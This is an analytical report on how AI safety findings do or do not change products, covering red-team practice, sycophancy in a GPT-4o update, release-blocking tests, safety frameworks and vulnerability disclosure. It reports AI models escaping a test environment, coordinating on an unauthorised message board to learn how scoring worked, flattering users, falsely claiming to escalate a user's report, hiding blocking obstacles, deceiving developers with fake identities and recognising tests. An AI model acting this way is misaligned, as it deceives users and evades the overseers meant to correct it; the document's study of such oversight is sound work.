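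Poor training can make a good tool misleading. In one study that Deng and colleagues describe, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results to defend the model. In another, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and explained away suspicious behaviour in a model. A company in this position can report that it runs the tests, but its staff may be less likely to notice a fault than before it adopted the tool.

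Training gaps also make it harder to pass a finding from one team to another. Engineers often struggle to explain test results to managers and designers, and people trained in law, ethics or design struggle to turn a principle into something an engineer can build. If the red team for the companion chatbot discussed earlier reported that it "handles crises badly in long conversations", the product team would still need to know how long is too long, what a good answer looks like and what score would count as fixed. If nobody has the skills to work this out, both teams may agree the problem is serious and still do nothing about it.

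Of the complaints practitioners raise, lack of time most directly affects whether findings are adopted. Model developers or product teams often set the timelines and budgets, leaving practitioners little time for testing. Interviewees in studies from 2024 and 2025 said they could check for bias only superficially as a result. Leaders frequently oppose people who argue for the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups struggle most because they are trying to survive and seldom have a dedicated team.

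Official guidance is often too general to help. One survey of more than 1,000 senior executives found that organisations had trouble applying large technology companies' published guidelines, largely because the guidelines don't correspond to particular stages of development. Practitioners who work on conversational products want tests of whole dialogues, but the standard fairness toolkits were designed for systems that sort things into categories. Some version of this complaint appears in more than 100 of the papers.

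Two earlier studies described much of this. Rakova and colleagues (2021) reported that the pursuit of profit and speed left responsible AI work short of resources, and argued that policies take effect only when a company's structure matches its daily practice. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) summarises three difficulties that Ali and colleagues (2023) identified: ethics loses priority as a launch approaches, it is hard to quantify at companies that rely on metrics, and reorganisations break up working relationships and cause teams to lose what they had learned. As a result, people who raise concerns take a personal risk.

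Later work strongly supports the point about launches, which appears throughout Deng and colleagues' review. The problem with metrics seems to have eased at some companies that now set targets for documentation, although these targets reward staff for writing documents whether or not the product changes. There is less evidence on reorganisations, but Deng and colleagues find that responsible AI jobs, particularly in design and policy, are often insecure, which would have a similar effect.

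A case at OpenAI shows how a finding can go unused without anyone rejecting it. In March 2025, OpenAI and a laboratory at MIT published troubling results about the heaviest users of ChatGPT. Safety researchers at the company suggested the product should nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. They weren't sure how hard to push the product team for this, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three employees said some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The company didn't take up the idea until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

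The colleagues' doubts may have been justified, and a weak study would be a poor reason to rebuild a product. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add and a company can remove it in a day, so it needed much less evidence than a major change would. The colleagues judged the quality of the study, but nobody seems to have been responsible for asking whether it was good enough to justify this particular remedy. It is unclear whether the reminders would have protected anyone, so the delay may have harmed users a great deal or hardly at all.

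### Pressure to let the defenders win

Red teamers face a particular difficulty because they succeed by finding faults in other people's work. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The red team's counterpart is the "blue team", which defends the system and is often made up of the developers who built it.

Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described red teaming that began just before public release. This timing matters because a fix can cost more once the software exists. For example, if a design change would prevent 40 units of harm and cost 2 units while the design is still on paper, the cost-benefit rule from the previous section requires only a 5% chance of success. If the same change would cost 16 units after the software is built, the rule requires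 a 40% chance. A finding can therefore justify a change during design but not after development, even though the danger is the same.

Some reluctance to rework a finished product is therefore reasonable. Ren and colleagues also blame sunk costs, what the company has already spent on the design. These are a bad reason to refuse, because the company can't recover that money either way.

Ren and colleagues call the refusal to make a necessary change *organisational resistance*. One of their examples comes from a tester on a weather forecasting system, whose team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The team also made the system produce false reports of weather disasters with some entertaining touches, which managers at first thought might promote the product on social media. When the managers realised how serious the flaw was, they became furious and ordered the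 attacks to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the blue team could not fix it. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. Another tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted at wanting the blue team to win, to avoid trouble later.

Both men were outsourced testers. Outside testing firms may want the client to hire them again, which gives them a reason to go easy that a company's own staff do not have. These two accounts show that the pressure exists, but not how common it is or whether it is as strong inside a company that tests its own products. Some in-house employees did describe milder tension. One, who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up, said colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

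*Organisational inertia* occurs earlier, when a red team finds little wrong because its working conditions discourage a thorough search. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the faults that the training would suggest, which are the ones their colleagues have already defended against. A manager told another interviewee to use his imagination and avoid any attack already documented online, on the assumption that engineers would have fixed it. The tests would therefore not reveal any documented attacks that still worked.

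The third pattern is *organisational mediocracy*, in which a company accepts that its product can do harm but removes only the worst of it. An engineer at an online shopping company said it would aim to be "the second least" compliant company on AI safety. She reasoned that regulators were unlikely to single out a company in that position, while the safest company would make its product less pleasant to use. This reasoning depends on competitors as much as on users, and it would change if regulators or competitors behaved differently.

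Red teams also tended to be small and junior. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Even if junior testers find a serious fault, it is harder for them than for senior engineers to insist on delaying a launch.

Some companies did better. One developer of a psychological therapy app arranged for a counsellor to see test users who showed signs of distress. At several organisations, the same people attacked the system and proposed the repairs, so no findings could be lost in a handover. But people who know the defences well may attack in predictable ways. Separating the two jobs brings a fresh perspective to the search for flaws but makes the handover harder.

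The sample is too small and unusual to show how often any of this happens. More than half of the interviewees had under a year of experience in red teaming. Ten worked for technology companies, and five were university researchers, who have no product team to persuade. The interviewers recruited partly through personal networks and heard little from the blue teams or managers the testers criticised. Chinese rules on AI output also shape the work in ways that may not apply elsewhere. The time pressure caused by late testing is the finding most likely to hold in other countries, because Deng and colleagues found the same shortage of time in a mainly Western literature.

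### Rules that staff follow and harms that continue

A company may have an excellent safety policy and an unsafe product. Ren and colleagues use two terms from Bromley and Powell (2012), who study organisations, to separate the ways in which this can happen:

- *Policy–practice decoupling* means that an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry out the practices that the policy calls for.
- *Means–ends decoupling* means that it does carry out the practices, but they fail to produce the result they were meant to produce.

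Staff may not be running a required test, or they may be running it faithfully when it measures the wrong thing. A company can address the first problem by supervising staff better or giving them more time, but closer supervision won't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

Deng and colleagues describe a likely case of policy–practice decoupling in finance, recruitment and health care. Companies there formally required fairness testing but rarely gave it systematic support or staff with the right skills. The testing remained improvised despite the requirement and legal pressure.

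Keyword checks illustrate means–ends decoupling. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked on a social media platform where a model writes comments under users' posts. Four people divided up a list of banned words, each watched for their share, and they discussed nothing beyond the list. A specialist testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any.

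Even if staff check perfectly for banned words, a chatbot could still use ordinary words to encourage a teenager to skip meals and hide it from her parents. The check might also block a helpful answer because it mentions suicide. A longer list would catch a few more bad answers and block a few more good ones, but it would not detect encouragement. The check does work when the word itself is harmful, as with a racial slur.

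Whether the keyword check counts as a failure depends on whose purpose it serves. Government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion compiled the longer list. If they wanted to keep certain terms out of public view, the check may do what they intended. It is decoupled from protecting users, but that may never have been its purpose. An analyst has to establish what a rule was for before calling it decoupled. Companies often describe that purpose more grandly than the people who wrote the rule would.

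The weather forecasting case is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the policy said. If it said only that a red team should attack the system before release, then staff carried out the policy but the exercise failed to make the system safer, which would be means–ends decoupling. If it also said that developers must fix what the red team found, then nobody carried out that part, and the gap is between policy and practice. A company can easily comply with a vague policy, because any activity can count as carrying it out.

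Outsiders can rarely tell the two forms apart because they usually have only the published policy. They would need records of what staff did to detect the first, and a measure of harm before and after to detect the second. Deng and colleagues warn that specialist roles, committees and documents can turn into "symbolic compliance", which satisfies a regulator without changing decisions about the product. They compare this to American employers' use of personnel procedures in response to anti-discrimination law. Courts came to treat those procedures as evidence of good faith, even at companies where practices stayed the same. Deng and colleagues say only that something similar may be emerging in AI. Many practitioners fear that their own work is becoming box-ticking, mostly because they lack the time to do it properly.

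### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

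Two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to judge their capabilities or to keep them secure, according to The New York Times, which viewed the messages (also available as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

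In 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company was committed to security, took every report or concern seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He also said that OpenAI recognised the need to move faster, had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In that account, he does not dispute that the emails exist or what the executives replied.

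The headline's word "ignored" is a little too strong for the emails, since the executives did reply. But they reportedly cited only the schedule. A considered refusal would also have addressed the risk, for instance by arguing that existing monitoring was enough or that a breakout was unlikely. The executives may have given such reasons elsewhere. On the published evidence, the finding reached people with the authority to act, and they based their decision on the launch date.

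It is much less certain that heeding the warning would have prevented the attack. The account describes the employees' concern only in general terms, so outsiders cannot compare what they asked for with what went wrong in July. In September, OpenAI said a review had found earlier cases in which models had reached the internet without permission and nobody had noticed at the time. This supports the employees, because better monitoring should catch such cases. But OpenAI also said that month that new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from breaking out and getting online, so more protection might have failed in July too. Still, hundreds of agents posting on an unauthorised message board seems like something a person watching the test could have spotted.

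Hindsight also makes the warning look clearer than it may have been. Suppose employees at a large AI company send executives 50 serious warnings a year, and one comes before a disaster. Reporters will hear about that one, but the executives had to respond to all 50 without knowing which it was, and a company that halted its tests for each would do little testing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many warnings it received or acted on. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes from test environments, so a company may have an escape without having dismissed a warning like this. According to 凤凰网, though, OpenAI has the most known cases, and its employees described other occasions when the company responded to security concerns slowly or not at all.

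Warnings also depend on people being willing to give them. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter to the company's oversight bodies from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang had helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. They wrote that staff had previously been able to raise concerns and disagree openly, and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do so. This is one side of a dispute, and people who have just lost their jobs have reason to interpret events negatively.

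If the letter is right about the earlier culture, fear was probably not the main obstacle when the two employees sent their emails. The executives heard their warnings, and the tests went on. A hotline or a promise of protection from retaliation would have changed little, because nobody had both the duty to weigh the warnings and the power to delay the tests. Fear would add a second obstacle that outsiders would find harder to see, since an unsent warning leaves no emails for a newspaper to find.

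### Who reads the conversations after release

Developers can also learn about faults by monitoring how people use a product. In early 2025, OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations people were having with ChatGPT. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The team may have done its assigned job well, but the job did not include looking for this harm. Red teams similarly tend to miss risks that their instructions don't mention.

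Such a search might have picked up the case of Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user. Over nearly a month in May 2025, the chatbot encouraged his beliefs that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) and found that the company's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages to Brooks. OpenAI therefore had the means to detect the problem, but the finding doesn't establish that the tools were running on ChatGPT at the time, or that anyone saw a warning.

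When Brooks then tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal alert. A user who believes such an answer has no reason to look for the real reporting channel, so the product itself can keep a finding from being reported.

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, when the company's systems detect a user who is planning to harm other people, they pass the conversation to a small team that can take action, such as banning the account. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, however, describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

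A small shortage of reviewers can cause a long delay. Suppose software flags 3,000 conversations a day and ten reviewers read 200 each, or 2,000 in total. The backlog grows by 1,000 a day and reaches 30,000 after 30 days. If the team reads conversations in the order they were flagged, a new one will then wait 15 days, which is too late to help someone in immediate danger. Reading the most urgent conversations first would help only if the software could identify them. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones an outsider would need to calculate the wait.

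Hiring many more readers would intrude on users' privacy, because users tell ChatGPT things they would not want a stranger to read. OpenAI has said that it plans to rely on fully automated detection and pass only the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small, carefully vetted team. It also plans to encrypt messages so that even the company cannot read them. This would protect privacy, but staff would depend more on what the software is built to detect. The software of early 2025 would not have alerted them to conversations like Brooks's.

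Even a quick review of a conversation may not change the product. A fault in the model's behaviour affects everyone who has a similar conversation, so banning one user's account doesn't fix it. To produce a finding, someone has to notice that many conversations go wrong in the same way and report the pattern to the team that trains the model. Some of the companies in Deng and colleagues' review now keep databases of failures that occur during use for this purpose, but a reviewer who is thousands of conversations behind has little time to add to them.

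## Who can stop a release

Safety work tends to lose priority as a launch approaches, so a finding is much more likely to change the product if someone has the authority to delay the launch over it. Some of the tests developers run are blocking tests, meaning that a bad result stops the release. Others are tracking tests, whose results developers record, often to compare one model with the next, but which don't stop a release by themselves. The same questions can serve as either kind of test, depending on what the company has decided to do about a bad score.

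### The argument for a power to delay

One could even argue that a finding changes a product only if someone is allowed to delay the launch because of it. Fixing a fault takes time, which launch schedules rarely allow for. If the people who set the schedule expect to lose more from a late launch than from a fault that may never come to light, a finding that cannot delay the launch will lose out to other work beforehand. If engineers then move on to the next launch once the product is out, the fix will keep being postponed.

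Safety findings can change a product even when nobody can delay its release. Some fixes, such as a new filter or instruction, are quick enough to fit any schedule. Many findings concern products already in use. OpenAI repaired the flaw in shared ChatGPT conversations eight days after researchers reported it. Companies also fix faults after release because customers complain or newspapers report on them. The power to delay a release matters most for faults in a model's trained behaviour that testers find late, because these are slow to repair.

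Someone, if only the chief executive, can nearly always stop a launch, so whether a finding stops one depends on whether that person accepts it as a reason. A test that can block a launch can also be useful without stopping one, because a team that knows about it in advance will probably run it early and fix any problems it reveals. A count of cancelled launches would therefore understate the effect of such tests.

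### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest account, reports that besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

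OpenAI already knew about the general problem of sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers at the company were also studying related issues, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. But none of this work had become part of the checks an update had to pass.

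The fault arose in training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover aims such as correctness, safety and pleasing users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

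Changing the signals' weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training will push the model towards flattery.

The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem.

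Before the launch, OpenAI tested and scored the update on skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff tried it by hand, and a small number of users received it in a trial. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. The release process had no test for sycophancy.

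OpenAI's scored tests of the update generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these unmeasured impressions justified holding back the update. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call".

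OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's system instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, reports that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

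This case supports the argument only in part. OpenAI could have stopped the launch and considered doing so, but it had no agreed way to weigh testers' doubts against good metrics. The first repair came after release, within about three days, and delayed nothing. OpenAI could make the repair that quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. The repair did not help anyone who had already acted on the chatbot's bad advice.

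OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect measures or testers' impressions and user trials looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

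### How much a tester's doubt should count

Whether OpenAI's decision to go ahead despite its testers' doubts was reasonable at the time depends on how often such doubts turn out to be right. A numerical example can make this clearer.

Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious fault. Expert testers flag 60% of the faulty updates, but they also flag 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound, so the testers flag 60 faulty updates and 90 sound ones. The chance that a flagged update is faulty is

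$$\frac{60}{60 + 90} = 40\%$$

A flag therefore raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 40%, even though most flags are false alarms. If the testers raise no flag, the chance falls to 40 in 850, or about 5%.

Suppose the company tries a flagged update on some users, and they like it. Whether this is reassuring depends on how often users like faulty updates. The table is based on the assumptions that users like 80% of sound updates and that testers' flags and users' reactions are related only through whether the update is faulty.

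| How users react to the fault | Share of faulty updates they like | Chance of a fault after a flag and a good trial |
|---|---|---|
| They dislike it | 20% | 14% |
| They don't notice it | 80% | 40% |
| They enjoy it | 95% | 44% |

If users like faulty and sound updates equally often, a good trial result leaves the chance of a fault at 40%, because the trial removes the same share of both groups and 48 faulty updates and 72 sound ones remain. A user trial is good evidence against faults that annoy people, such as slow or garbled answers, but no evidence against faults they cannot see. Sycophancy may be worse, because pleasing people too much could improve a model's results in the trial.

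The trial can still matter to the decision, since people lose more when an update they enjoy is delayed. Under the cost-benefit rule from the section on evidence, a 40% chance of a fault justifies a delay if the harm the delay would prevent, if the fault is real, is more than two and a half times the loss from waiting.

A delay can also be short. The company could respond to a flag by running a more specific test. If the test catches 90% of faulty updates and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones, it will fail 54 of the 60 flagged faulty updates and 9 of the 90 flagged sound ones. The chance of a fault is then 86% for a flagged update that fails and 7% for one that passes. In April 2025, OpenAI would have had to work out what the testers were noticing and then write a test for it. But even a rough test would probably have been more informative than asking more users whether they liked the model.

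How much weight a flag deserves depends on the testers' record. If OpenAI's testers had flagged 40% of sound updates instead of 10%, a flag would have raised the chance of a fault only to 14%, and OpenAI would have had a better reason to launch. A company can estimate its testers' rates by recording every doubt before launch and checking later which updates caused trouble. It would also have to investigate the updates it held back to learn how many were sound.

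### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI soon began to publish measurements of sycophancy. Its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, gives scores of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o model and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes these scores along with results from early trials on real traffic, which measured the sycophancy that the April trial had missed. In these early trials, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

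The rollback does not seem to have solved the problem. In the same figures, the most recent GPT-4o model still scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5. Allan Brooks's long delusional exchange with ChatGPT, described in the previous section, also took place in May 2025, after OpenAI withdrew the April update.

In May 2025, emotional reliance was a research topic at OpenAI but not yet part of its release process. By October, the company had created a test for it and reported the test among the baseline safety evaluations in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

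It is harder to tell whether these tests can block a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 even though one version handled some self-harm prompts worse than its predecessor. Either that test was only used for tracking, or the drop was too small to trigger a block. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on hallucination and deceiving users, subjects the company had mostly just tracked in early 2025. But readers can't tell from a published score what score would have stopped the launch.

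### The model OpenAI held back

The best evidence that a test of behaviour can stop a release at OpenAI came in September 2026, when the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

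Zeff reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay. Both descriptions are partly right. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI gave up this version but said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

In both this case and the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had an attractive product and some evidence against it. The evidence in 2025 was a few testers' impressions, while in 2026 it included test results that staff could compare with the previous model's. The later decision is therefore some evidence that OpenAI will keep its promise to treat deception as a blocking concern. It is little evidence that OpenAI will keep its promise to block a launch on impressions alone, which would have made a difference in April 2025.

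The circumstances were also unusual. The week before, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A company under less scrutiny might have interpreted the same scores more generously. However, OpenAI held the model back despite commercial pressure to release it. Its annual conference for software developers was also the next day, and Jackson notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

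Blocking a new model's release does not fix problems in the model already in use. On the day news of the decision broke, the UK AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers. A rule about releases cannot address such a finding, because the company has to repair or withdraw a product that people are using.

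Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this fault "blocker deception". OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduced the omissions.

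The new model therefore shipped with a loss of honesty similar in kind to one that had helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The second fault may have been smaller or easier to contain, but unless OpenAI publishes the scores at which it would block a release, outsiders cannot tell whether it applied the same standard both times.

Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision, but that such decisions should not be left to private companies, because each has a strong financial reason to offer the best model on the market. One good decision is weak evidence that OpenAI will keep making them, and no evidence about what its competitors would do.

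### Safety frameworks

A company can also decide in advance which test results will stop a release. Safety frameworks do this for the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. They consist largely of if-then rules. If tests show a model has reached a certain level of capability, the company must have safeguards of a certain strength. Ideally, the rules also require it to stop if it doesn't have them.

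OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability that require safeguards. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's top leadership can reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

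In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each one on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. A score of 0% means a framework doesn't mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest standard.

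| Group | What it covers | Median | Best company | Best of every company combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting the maximum acceptable risk and the thresholds for action | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Specifying safeguards and checking that they keep working | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
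| Risk governance | Deciding who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best performer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between the median and the best scores is widest in governance, where good rules already exist but few companies have adopted them.

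The companies scored low on the commitments that matter most for stopping a release. Four got 50% for their policy on halting development when safeguards are insufficient, and the other eight got 25% or less. OpenAI commits to halting development at critical thresholds but doesn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. No company sets a clear numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often jailbreaks succeed. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision.

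These scores rate documents rather than behaviour, and a company would get credit for setting a threshold even if it was much too high. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Some companies have since changed their policies, including Anthropic, which revised its commitment to pause. The assessment is still good evidence that an outsider cannot predict from most of these documents when a company would stop.

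Safety frameworks would almost certainly not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because most cover two to four kinds of catastrophic risk, and chatbot flattery isn't one of them. The release decision can also come too late for the risks that frameworks do cover, as with the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major training run that uses reward signals.

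### Easy tests and too many tests

One objection to letting tests block a release is that it gives companies a reason to choose easy ones. A team whose launch depends on a score will prefer a lenient pass mark and familiar questions, and may also train the model on whatever the test measures. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the fall in sycophancy but warns that training against its obvious forms may teach a model subtler ones that users don't notice. The score would then improve more than the behaviour.

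Models that can recognise a test make this worse. The UK institute noted that GPT-6 Astra often appeared to know it was in a simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A company can make its launch tests harder to distort by having someone outside the launch team choose them, setting the pass mark before the results arrive, and keeping some of the questions secret. It can also use some tests only for tracking. No launch depends on these, so people have less reason to distort them, and they may give a more accurate picture of the model.

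Making every test a blocking test would cause a different problem. Suppose a company has 20 blocking tests, each of which wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time, and that these errors are independent. The share of sound models that fail at least one test is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Managers who see tests block most of their good models will start to overrule the tests, even when the tests are right. A few blocking tests for serious harms, with a second check after any failure, are better than a long list that everyone expects to ignore.

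### Rules that the company can rewrite

A company that writes its own rules can also change them. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. SaferAI found other commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification. OpenAI and Anthropic also allow themselves to consider competitors' practices when judging whether their own safeguards are adequate, so one company's lower standard could lead the others to lower theirs.

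A company can revise its safety rules without weakening them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Eleven days later, it announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The measures in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) are mostly additions, although the timing looks suspicious. The company had paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run of this kind on hold, and expanded its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. It also required stronger evidence that models were behaving as intended throughout training.

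The people who apply the rules can also change. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Some flexibility is necessary because a threshold written for one generation of models may make no sense for the next. SaferAI complains that without a public list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

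Standards can slip even if nobody rewrites them. Suppose a company compares each model only with the one before and accepts a failure rate up to 5% higher as normal variation. After ten releases at that limit, the failure rate would be about 63% higher than at the start, though no single comparison would have looked alarming. The company could prevent this by also comparing every model with a fixed standard.

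### Harms that nobody listed

The most serious objection to blocking tests is that they catch only the harms someone thought to test for. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process in April 2025, so making its existing tests stricter would not have helped. SaferAI found the same weakness at all 12 companies it rated. Each scored 10% or less on processes for finding new kinds of risk before release, and nine scored 10% or less on watching for them afterwards.

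Releasing a product in stages can limit the damage from an unlisted harm. If OpenAI had given the April update to 1% of its weekly users for the first few days, about five million people would have had it instead of as many as 500 million. But a staged release exposes a fault only if someone monitors the right signs. OpenAI didn't monitor them in its small trial and recognised the problem only after the full release.

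People who test a model by hand can notice problems that nobody has listed, so they should have some power to delay a launch when they have doubts. Giving every tester a permanent veto would be excessive, since most flags in the numerical example were false alarms. A short delay, during which somebody has to investigate the doubt and answer it in writing, would be much less disruptive.

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for monitoring its models in training and testing. If the monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule for launches could allow days instead of minutes and keep the same burden of proof. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to find out why the GPT-4o update felt wrong to its testers before releasing it, and the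 testers would not have had to show that it was harmful.

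## Findings reported by outside researchers

Outside researchers cannot delay a launch, but they can usually publish what they find. In software security, this is their main source of influence over the company that makes the product. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed time. The delay gives users a chance to get protection before attackers learn of the flaw, and the company has a reason to act quickly because publication is coming.

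### How coordinated disclosure works for software

The researcher sends the vendor a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The vendor confirms it, judges how serious it is, and writes and releases a patch. The researcher then publishes the details. If several vendors have the same flaw, or a vendor doesn't answer, a coordinator can step in. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It contacts the affected vendors, helps arrange a publication date and issues a public notice once fixes are out.

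Many researchers set a fixed deadline for publishing the flaws they report. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets one for flaws its models find in other people's software. The deadline is 90 days for flaws Anthropic reports before 2027. After that, it will be 30 days for the two most serious grades and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a patch if that comes first. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days. If the software's maintainers don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and to publish when the deadline passes.

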